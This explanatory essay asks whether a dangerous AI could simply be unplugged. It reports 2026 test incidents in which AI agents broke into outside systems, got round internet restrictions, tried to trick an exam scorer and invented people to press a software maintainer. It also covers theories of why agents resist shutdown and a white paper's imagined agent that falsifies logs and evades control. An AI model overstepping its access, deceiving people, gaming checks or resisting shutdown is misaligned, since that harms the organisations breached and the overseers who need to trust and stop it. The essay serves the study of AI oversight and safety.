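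The last experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. That is a large effect, but the ratio doesn't show how much people gave, and the average donation may still have been small. All the conversations were also in writing, whereas canvassers normally work on doorsteps or by telephone, where a friendly face or voice helps them.

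Hackenburg and colleagues also found a fairly ordinary reason for the advantage, which was that AI could produce more information faster. When they restricted an AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts did just as well. The AI therefore doesn't seem to have had a special power over people's minds, though in practice chatbots aren't limited to human speed.

The study is only indirect evidence about Neil deGrasse Tyson's fear that a clever AI might talk him out of pulling the plug. Its participants had no reason to resist, whereas an engineer in charge of an off switch would presumably have instructions and colleagues. It is also easier to agree to give to a children's charity than to agree to leave a dangerous system running.

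### Machinery, and three attacks by people

Computers already run pumps, lifts, trains and production lines. A control program sends a number, such as a speed or a valve position, to a small industrial computer, which changes the current to a motor whether or not the number is right. AI does not control most of these machines today, but developers are starting to connect it to them deliberately. Anthropic is trying out a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, working with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers.

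Attacks by people have shown that malicious software can cause physical damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected the control systems of Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has admitted responsibility.

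The operators at Natanz could have stopped the centrifuges at any time while the Stuxnet worm was damaging them, but like Wiener's patient with ataxia, they lacked the signals that would have shown them something was wrong. The plant kept its control computers off the internet, but somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick.

WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May 2017, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers around the world and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000. The government later put the cost at £92 million. A study of hospital records found no significant rise in deaths.

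WannaCry also had an off switch of sorts, because the worm checked for a particular web address before it ran. On the first day, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered that address, which stopped most of the spread but didn't unlock the files on computers already infected. More than half of the 81 affected trusts had no infected computers, and some of those were disrupted because they switched off their own systems as a precaution.

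Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked some of its business computers, but not the ones that control the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down because it feared the attack would spread, and began to restart it on 12 May. Thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the American government recovered roughly half of it. Most of the physical disruption came from the company's decision to shut the pipeline down, and it's hard to say whether leaving it running would have been worse.

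None of the three attacks involved an AI agent. People wrote and launched the software, and for Stuxnet they had detailed knowledge of one plant and probably the resources of a state. The attacks show that a bad instruction can break a machine or close a clinic once it reaches the right computer, but not that an AI system could produce the instruction or get it there. The harm was also limited. Iran replaced its centrifuges, and the hospitals and the pipeline resumed operating.

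### What AI agents reached in 2026

In tests in 2026, agents got into real systems without permission, which provides evidence about the earlier part of the chain. The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July, during a cyber-security exam OpenAI had set for its agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

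Each agent in this count is a single run of a model, so the 1,200 agents were not 1,200 different AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs in total. The counts are approximate. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's passwords and keys, but that there was no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In the following week, they took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

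OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once without understanding what they were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They rebuilt the faulty service, accidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the company's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), as OpenAI was finding out what had happened, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen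 passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The most serious case involved four runs, in which Claude took passwords and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the passwords it collected there to get further into that company's systems. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing and that Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the other.

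In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an agent the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine. When a website blocked some of the information, the agent got round the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent reached the computers behind a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. It saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, but the portal holds no individual patients' data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI told the government 30 days after discovering the breach, by writing to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the agent.

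The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

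| Incident | Start | When somebody noticed | What ended it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face within five days; OpenAI on 19–20 July | Many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues; Hugging Face |
| Three organisations | April, for the earliest | Anthropic on 23–24 July | One model stopped by itself; a software registry removed the malicious package after about an hour; the other four runs did not stop on finding that the target was real | Anthropic |
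| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI on 11 August, after 54 days | No reported intervention | TechRadar |
| AISI tests | 25 July | AISI on 28 July | AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert | AISI |

Shutting the agents down clearly worked only in the AISI case, and even there they had been active for up to three days. An agent had also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. AISI had to ask GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to help remove what remained. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended on 12 July. It can't have been because OpenAI had recognised the attack, since it didn't do so for another week.

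Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* mentions further cases, cyber-security experiments in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. All four incidents in the table happened during tests, three of them with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and none is known to have injured anyone or damaged a machine. There is therefore no known case in which an AI agent acted without permission and caused serious physical harm. AI agents did act without permission in the 2026 incidents, but the serious physical harm came from the attacks by people.

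It seems that an AI agent could do harm in the same way a criminal hacker does, because a hospital computer that accepts a criminal's instruction will accept the same instruction from an agent. It is less clear how easily an agent could get that far. Stuxnet's makers had to know how one particular plant worked, and breaking into a statistics website doesn't require comparable knowledge.

### Design failure or rebellion?

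Several experts think people have drawn the wrong lesson from these incidents. "I refuse to believe that AI did this. OpenAI did this," the mathematician Cathy O'Neil told the BBC after the Hugging Face attack, according to Zee News. She recalled a computer fault that led American Airlines to cancel hundreds of flights, and asked people to imagine the airline explaining that its computer was smarter than its staff.

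Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to direct work on machine learning ethics at X, says that companies give agents "tools and credentials they do not need", and that talk of a big off switch lets the industry avoid this problem. She also wants companies to have effective ways to shut their systems down. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, says in an interview published by the institute that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks describing the models as autonomous excuses the company and makes its product look powerful. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar complaint in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

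Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and the company calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI gave its agents an exam of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

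The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a rather petty motive. They already knew how to produce the exam's answers by cheating, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack didn't improve their marks.

But poor engineering doesn't explain everything. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, and attacked it anyway. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real. AISI worded some tasks so badly that the agent wrongly concluded it had to go beyond the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI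 concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model do what its developers intend) as of security.

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position. It agrees that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But it says controlling agents is not a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as the agents do. This fits the evidence better than Khlaaf's "perfectly prevented", which is easier to say after an investigation has found the weaknesses.

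A product can be dangerous even when the company that made it is to blame. A badly designed boiler has no intentions, and its manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, but the explosion can still injure people nearby.

### If the critics are right

The critics' account helps "just unplug it" in one respect. If no agent rebelled, people have less reason to imagine one fighting for control of the switch. AISI's agents stopped when AISI stopped them, and the institute reports no resistance. (Chowdhury does warn that systems trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle.)

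The same account weakens the first premise, that someone notices the danger in time. An agent without malice looks like it is doing its job, and the one in Australia was looking up health statistics. If O'Neil and Khlaaf are right that the companies were careless, the people best able to switch the agents off weren't watching them. Better monitoring could fix this, and OpenAI says it has improved its own, but safety would then depend on the monitoring at least as much as on the off switch.

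In two of the incidents, the companies thought they had already unplugged their agents from the internet, but that safeguard failed. OpenAI had disabled internet access for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but its agents found a way round the restriction. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet, though the company believed they weren't.

Chowdhury's criticism suggests giving agents less access in the first place. Unlike an off switch, this works even when nobody is awake to intervene, because an agent without the bank password can't pay the wrong person. But a firm that wants its bills paid automatically has to give the agent that access, which also lets it make mistaken payments.

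Asking a person to approve each important action is a compromise. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* reassures readers that everyday AI tools require explicit confirmation before they send emails, change files or move money. Summer Yue had told her email agent to ask for confirmation, but her rule was only an instruction to the model. It would have been much safer if the separate program that carried out the deletions had required her approval.

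Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing the off switch before relying on it. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The organisation would have to test the agents together, since tests of single agents can miss what 700 can do as a group. Such a drill would provide some of the evidence that "just unplug it" usually lacks. It wouldn't have ended the intrusion in Australia any sooner, because nobody knew about the intrusion for 54 days.

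## Would an AI system have a reason to avoid being switched off?

The agents that AISI stopped in July 2026 did not resist. Some researchers expect more capable systems to resist, because a machine can't finish its work after someone has switched it off. This argument doesn't require the machine to be afraid, conscious or fond of being alive.

### The instrumental argument

An instrumental reason to want something is that it helps to reach another goal. Most people want money for instrumental reasons. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Stuart Russell's example of such a reason in a machine: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

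Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring someone coffee, and it picks whichever action makes the coffee most likely to arrive. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee probably won't arrive. If the robot can work this out, and can make a shutdown less likely by taking a route that avoids the person with the switch, it will take that route unless the detour puts the coffee at risk. The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown because it has to stay on to deliver the coffee, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason.

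Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he considers what roboticists tell nervous onlookers: "We can always unplug it!" An unplugged robot plays no chess, so a robot whose only goal is to play chess would try to prevent the unplugging. If it expected the roboticist to keep trying, it would have a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal would count against murder. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) adds that the robot should also copy itself if the copies would let it play more chess. "Just unplug it" assumes that someone can stop the system and that no copy runs elsewhere, and this robot would have a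 reason to make both assumptions false.

The conclusion about murder depends on the robot having no goal except chess. If it also gave enough weight to the roboticist's life, it could have a reason to avoid being unplugged and a stronger reason not to hurt anyone. Omohundro also allows exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

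The argument doesn't apply to most existing software either. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which probably doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent them from doing so. Whether it stops depends only on what people want. ("Know" and "want" are shorthand when the subject is a machine. Thornley means that a system acts as if it had knowledge and goals, whether or not it has a mind.)

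AI experts are divided about future systems. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. In the survey, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name, so at least some of those who agreed must have had other reasons.

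### The off-switch game

Some goals give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot is considering an action, such as booking an expensive flight. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

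Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 10% chance of losing them 20. Acting at once is worth 7 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), and switching itself off is worth nothing. Letting the person decide is worth 9 points on average (0.9 × 10) if the person never makes a mistake, because they allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. This is the robot's best option, so it has no reason to resist being switched off, which would happen only when the action would do harm.

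Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. Good actions then go ahead only 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so waiting is worth 5.7 points (0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20). Acting at once is still worth 7, so the robot does better by bypassing the person. Most of the loss comes from good actions the person stops by mistake. If the person's error rate is *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e* points, which is more than 7 only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

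A robot that is less sure about the action can put up with more human error:

| | Robot 90% sure the action is good | Robot 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 7 | −2 |
| Switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for a person who never errs | 9 | 6 |
| Waiting for a person who errs 30% of the time | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Error rate at which waiting stops being best | 18% | 43% |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. Instead of a flat 30% error rate, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They add that sometimes a machine shouldn't offer anyone the switch. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school should not give the child an off button.

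The game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown, but someone would still have to build a machine that tries to serve people and has the right amount of doubt about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that too little doubt makes a machine hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective. In their model, the person is also the robot's only source of information about whether the action is good. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that obedience and usefulness can conflict, because an agent that understands well what an imperfect person wants may serve that person better by not following instructions literally.

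Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people reason imperfectly, a robot will disable its switch unless it has some uncertainty. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the robot may each see only part of the situation. A sensible person might then stop a good action because they lack information the robot has, and a robot that expected this would have less reason to wait.

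### Why it is hard to specify an agent that accepts shutdown

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to add a shutdown button to an agent whose goals might be wrong. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed the button, but not to try to prevent or cause the press. Any new software the agent built should obey the button too. If no one pressed the button, the agent should do its job as usual.

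An obvious way to get an AI agent to accept being switched off is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it's hard to set the size of the reward. If the agent gets less from shutting down than from carrying on, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it gets more, it has a reason to get somebody to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Making the two equal works only until circumstances change. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it can achieve much more by carrying on, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. A possible solution is to adjust the reward automatically so that the agent always expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. This is a version of an idea from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that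 turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one might not.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in the version they tested. The first is that the agent has no reason to make sure a shutdown works properly. Suppose it writes the software for heavy building machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort, but the agent gets full compensation for a shutdown either way, so it doesn't make that effort. Pressing the button would then stop the agent and leave the machines running.

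The second fault is that the agent can manipulate its compensation, which depends on how well it would expect to do if nobody pressed the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a mechanical arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points, so the compensation after tails would also be 10. The agent therefore has a reason to get itself shut down whenever it receives bad news. If it can't reach the button, it might do something destructive so that people will press it.

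Nobody would deliberately build such an agent, and Soares and colleagues say they don't expect to use these methods to attach buttons to real ones. They study the button as a simple example of the larger problem of making a machine accept correction when its makers have got its goals wrong. They say programming a simple agent to shut down is straightforward, but the problem arises with agents capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

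They also found it hard to say what "shut down" should mean. An agent halfway through constructing a building could stop immediately, which might endanger people nearby. Or it could first take down what it had built, but it would have to keep running for hours or days.

### Later proposals

Thornley proved three more general theorems about the problem. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This is awkward for developers because an agent needs patience to complete a long project.

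Thornley's work led to a proposal for agents that care how well they do in the time available but not how long they have. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to postpone a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that researchers have trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid-based games. But Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can end a game early or press a button to extend it and collect more coins. An agent trained by this method chooses between the two at random, however many coins the longer game offers.

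Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Omohundro thought this kind of goal was irrelevant to most real systems. Developers could use such a system as a tripwire that warns them of dangerous abilities. But the system may manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem Soares and colleagues identified. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this.

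Another idea is to make obeying a shutdown command infinitely more important to an agent than any task, which Perez attributes to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The agent would then never trade a little disobedience for a large benefit. But Soares and colleagues had already warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

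Thorstad's main reply is that Thornley's theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks than drop them, but it drops them when he asks. An AI agent might similarly prefer to keep running and still stop when someone tells it to. The request is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, and the agent may also care about doing what people want. Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him, and he argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why an agent would ignore even an emphatic warning.

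This is a fair criticism of inferring a catastrophe from the theorems, but the comparison with dogs makes machines look too safe. People have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years and can physically restrain most of them. Thorstad also assumes that the agent cares about what people want or treats their requests as evidence. Much of Soares and Thornley's worry is about whether developers can reliably make it do so.

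### Objection: a trained model may have no lasting goals

The instrumental argument applies to systems that choose actions to reach a goal. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and it may have nothing left to pursue when the conversation ends. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that it may not be right to describe AI systems as maximising goals.

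In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting petrol. He argues that a system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Even if he is right, consistency doesn't determine what the system values. A consistent system could value doing what people ask, including when they ask it to stop.

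Thornley answers more simply that AI companies are trying to build agents that pursue goals. Customers want agents that finish the work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept pursuing their exam answers for days. The goal doesn't have to be permanent. An agent whose task lasts until Friday has an instrumental reason to avoid being shut down before then, though not afterwards. The objection is therefore strongest for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, and it weakens as companies give agents longer tasks.

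### Objection: people design the goals

A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It is a counterexample to the simplest version of an objection some people raise, that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to protect itself.

A better version of this argument is that people can also decide what else the machine cares about. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help achieve its goals. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a thought experiment of Russell's in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so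 that it can test treatments on them. The model refused to do this and explained why it would be wrong.

Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that it was "extremely hard" to give machines goals that fit human values, though he warned that simple proposals tend to produce the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form. Companies say they want machines that accept shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown.

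However, developers can't write a rule like that directly into a model, as they can in a document. They train the model by a kind of automated trial and error, and Thornley says even the engineers have little idea what goes on inside it. Thorstad gives examples of training that went wrong. One agent, meant to open chests with keys, learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. Another was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, so it put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing them.

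Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand much better what people mean. They do, but a system can understand an instruction and still disobey it, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. GPT-4o's good answer in a chat is also weak evidence of what an agent would do if being shut down would make it fail a long task. But cheating in an exam is much less serious than letting humanity die in order to keep running, and Thorstad is right that no known training failure has been nearly that extreme. Good design could prevent an agent from resisting shutdown, but developers can't yet be sure that their designs do.

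### Objection: tests may show confusion or imitation

Even Thorstad accepts that some leading models have resisted shutdown in some tests. But this may not have been because they worked out that staying on would help them reach a goal.

Models that kept working in shutdown tests may have had conflicting instructions. A model told to finish a task and then warned of a shutdown may carry on because it is following the first instruction. Thorstad concludes that the tests provide little evidence of resistance when people clearly state both the shutdown request and the reason for it.

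Or the models may have been imitating people. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that this behaviour most likely comes from training data full of writing that reflects the human instinct to survive. The data probably also includes many stories about computers that resist being switched off, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

An agent that disables its off switch may have misunderstood an instruction or be copying a film, but neither explanation makes the switch more reliable. People often give unclear instructions, especially in an emergency.

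What developers should do and expect depends on why models resist being switched off. If the cause is unclear instructions, clearer ones ought to solve the problem, and if models learn resistance from their training, different training might. But if the instrumental argument is right, resistance could become more common as agents get better at planning, even if developers removed every story about a rebellious robot from the training data. *Existential Indifference* says that today's models don't work out a goal of self-preservation for themselves, but it still proposes building future systems without one.

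Nobody knows yet which explanation will matter most in more capable systems. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in September 2026 that stopping the agents in the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. By the same reasoning, resistance in today's models doesn't prove that later ones will resist.

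Perez recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and adding outside controls that work whether or not it cooperates, because nobody can guarantee that a stop mechanism inside the agent will work. Even an agent with a strong reason to keep running can't act on that reason unless it can interfere with its power supply, its network connection or the people in charge of them.

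## Can a running AI system be cut off by physical means?

A data centre usually keeps running when it loses grid power, because its owner has spent a lot of money to make sure it does, but an engineer inside the building can switch off its computers in minutes. Whether people can physically stop an AI system therefore depends on who is trying and whether the system can also run somewhere else.

### How a data centre gets its power

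High-voltage lines bring electricity to a large data centre, where transformers lower the voltage. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which has its own batteries, before reaching the computers. If the grid voltage drops, the batteries take over almost instantly. They typically last only a few minutes, but that gives diesel generators time to start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or more, and tankers can bring extra. The changeover is automatic, so the computers keep running.

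Some sites have less backup than this. A developer can restart training from a saved copy after a power cut, so it may not buy generators for all its training computers. But an agent that handles customers' bills probably runs on computers with full backup.

Two incidents in Virginia illustrate how data centres use backup power. On 10 July 2024, a power line failed and demand on the grid fell by 1,500 megawatts. AI CERTs, which sells AI courses, explains that data centres may switch to their own generators after a brief dip in voltage. A year later, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, in the state's main cluster of data centres. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that the data centres the substation served used backup power for several days.

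The American government relies on this ability too. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Officials assumed that the computers would stay on.

Disconnecting a large site can also put other customers' power supply at risk. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so when 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared in 2024, power plants had to cut output quickly to avoid a wider failure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) reports that single sites can now draw more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), and that grid operators lack dependable ways to monitor and control them. A utility could reduce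 the risk by warning power plant operators first and disconnecting the site in stages, but this would take longer.

### Sites with their own power plants

Some data centres get electricity from power plants next door. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* calls this behind-the-meter generation because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's grid. One example is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over air pollution from the data centre's gas turbines. The NAACP alleges that at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, were on the site in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

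Anthropic is also investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The article cites an estimate by Howden, an insurance broker, that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from other sources if they kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid.

If a utility disconnected such a site, the turbines would keep supplying it with power, but they need gas, which normally arrives by pipeline, so someone could stop them by closing a valve. That would involve a different company and different rules, and any diesel generators could keep the computers running for a while. For Colossus 2, it would also involve a second state, because the turbines are across the border in Mississippi. The government might not want to close the valve, since the Defense Department has called the data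 centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

Turbines make a data centre hard to hide, and people living near Colossus 2 would know where it is. TechRadar compares the noise at some sites to that of an international airport, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes fights over permits and pollution.

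### Six ways to stop an AI system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October 2026, examines whether American officials could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

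| Rung | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor what the system is doing | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its passwords | The developer or cloud company | The agent has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
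| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order would take time |
| 5 | Force companies to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the site's landlord | Officials have to reach many companies, one missed connection is a problem, and their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
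| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unable to act, or may refuse to, perhaps for commercial reasons. The system may have turned the developer's passwords and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

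A capable hostile system could cause all four at once, even if they seem very unlikely to coincide by chance. For example, it could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false records so that nothing looked wrong. The agents that AISI stopped in July 2026 did not behave like that, though one did try to deceive a software maintainer.

The white paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary case. A developer licenses its model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber-security work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no way to control the agent or the computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new passwords for itself. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't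 notice because the agent has been falsifying its logs.

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in a case like this, where the system is dangerous enough to need stopping and runs on identifiable computers, but the developer can't stop it. In a much worse emergency, they say, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

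According to Colgan and colleagues, no US official could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. It may be difficult to find where the agent is physically running, for example, and there are several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power could also keep a data centre running after it lost its grid connection, as happened in two recent events, including the Loudoun County fire.

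Part of the legal difficulty is that no single authority regulates electricity. Pillsbury, an American law firm, explains that federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states oversee local distribution, retail sales and utilities' duty to serve customers. A federal agency might be the first to learn that an AI system was dangerous, but states mostly set the rules for disconnecting a customer.

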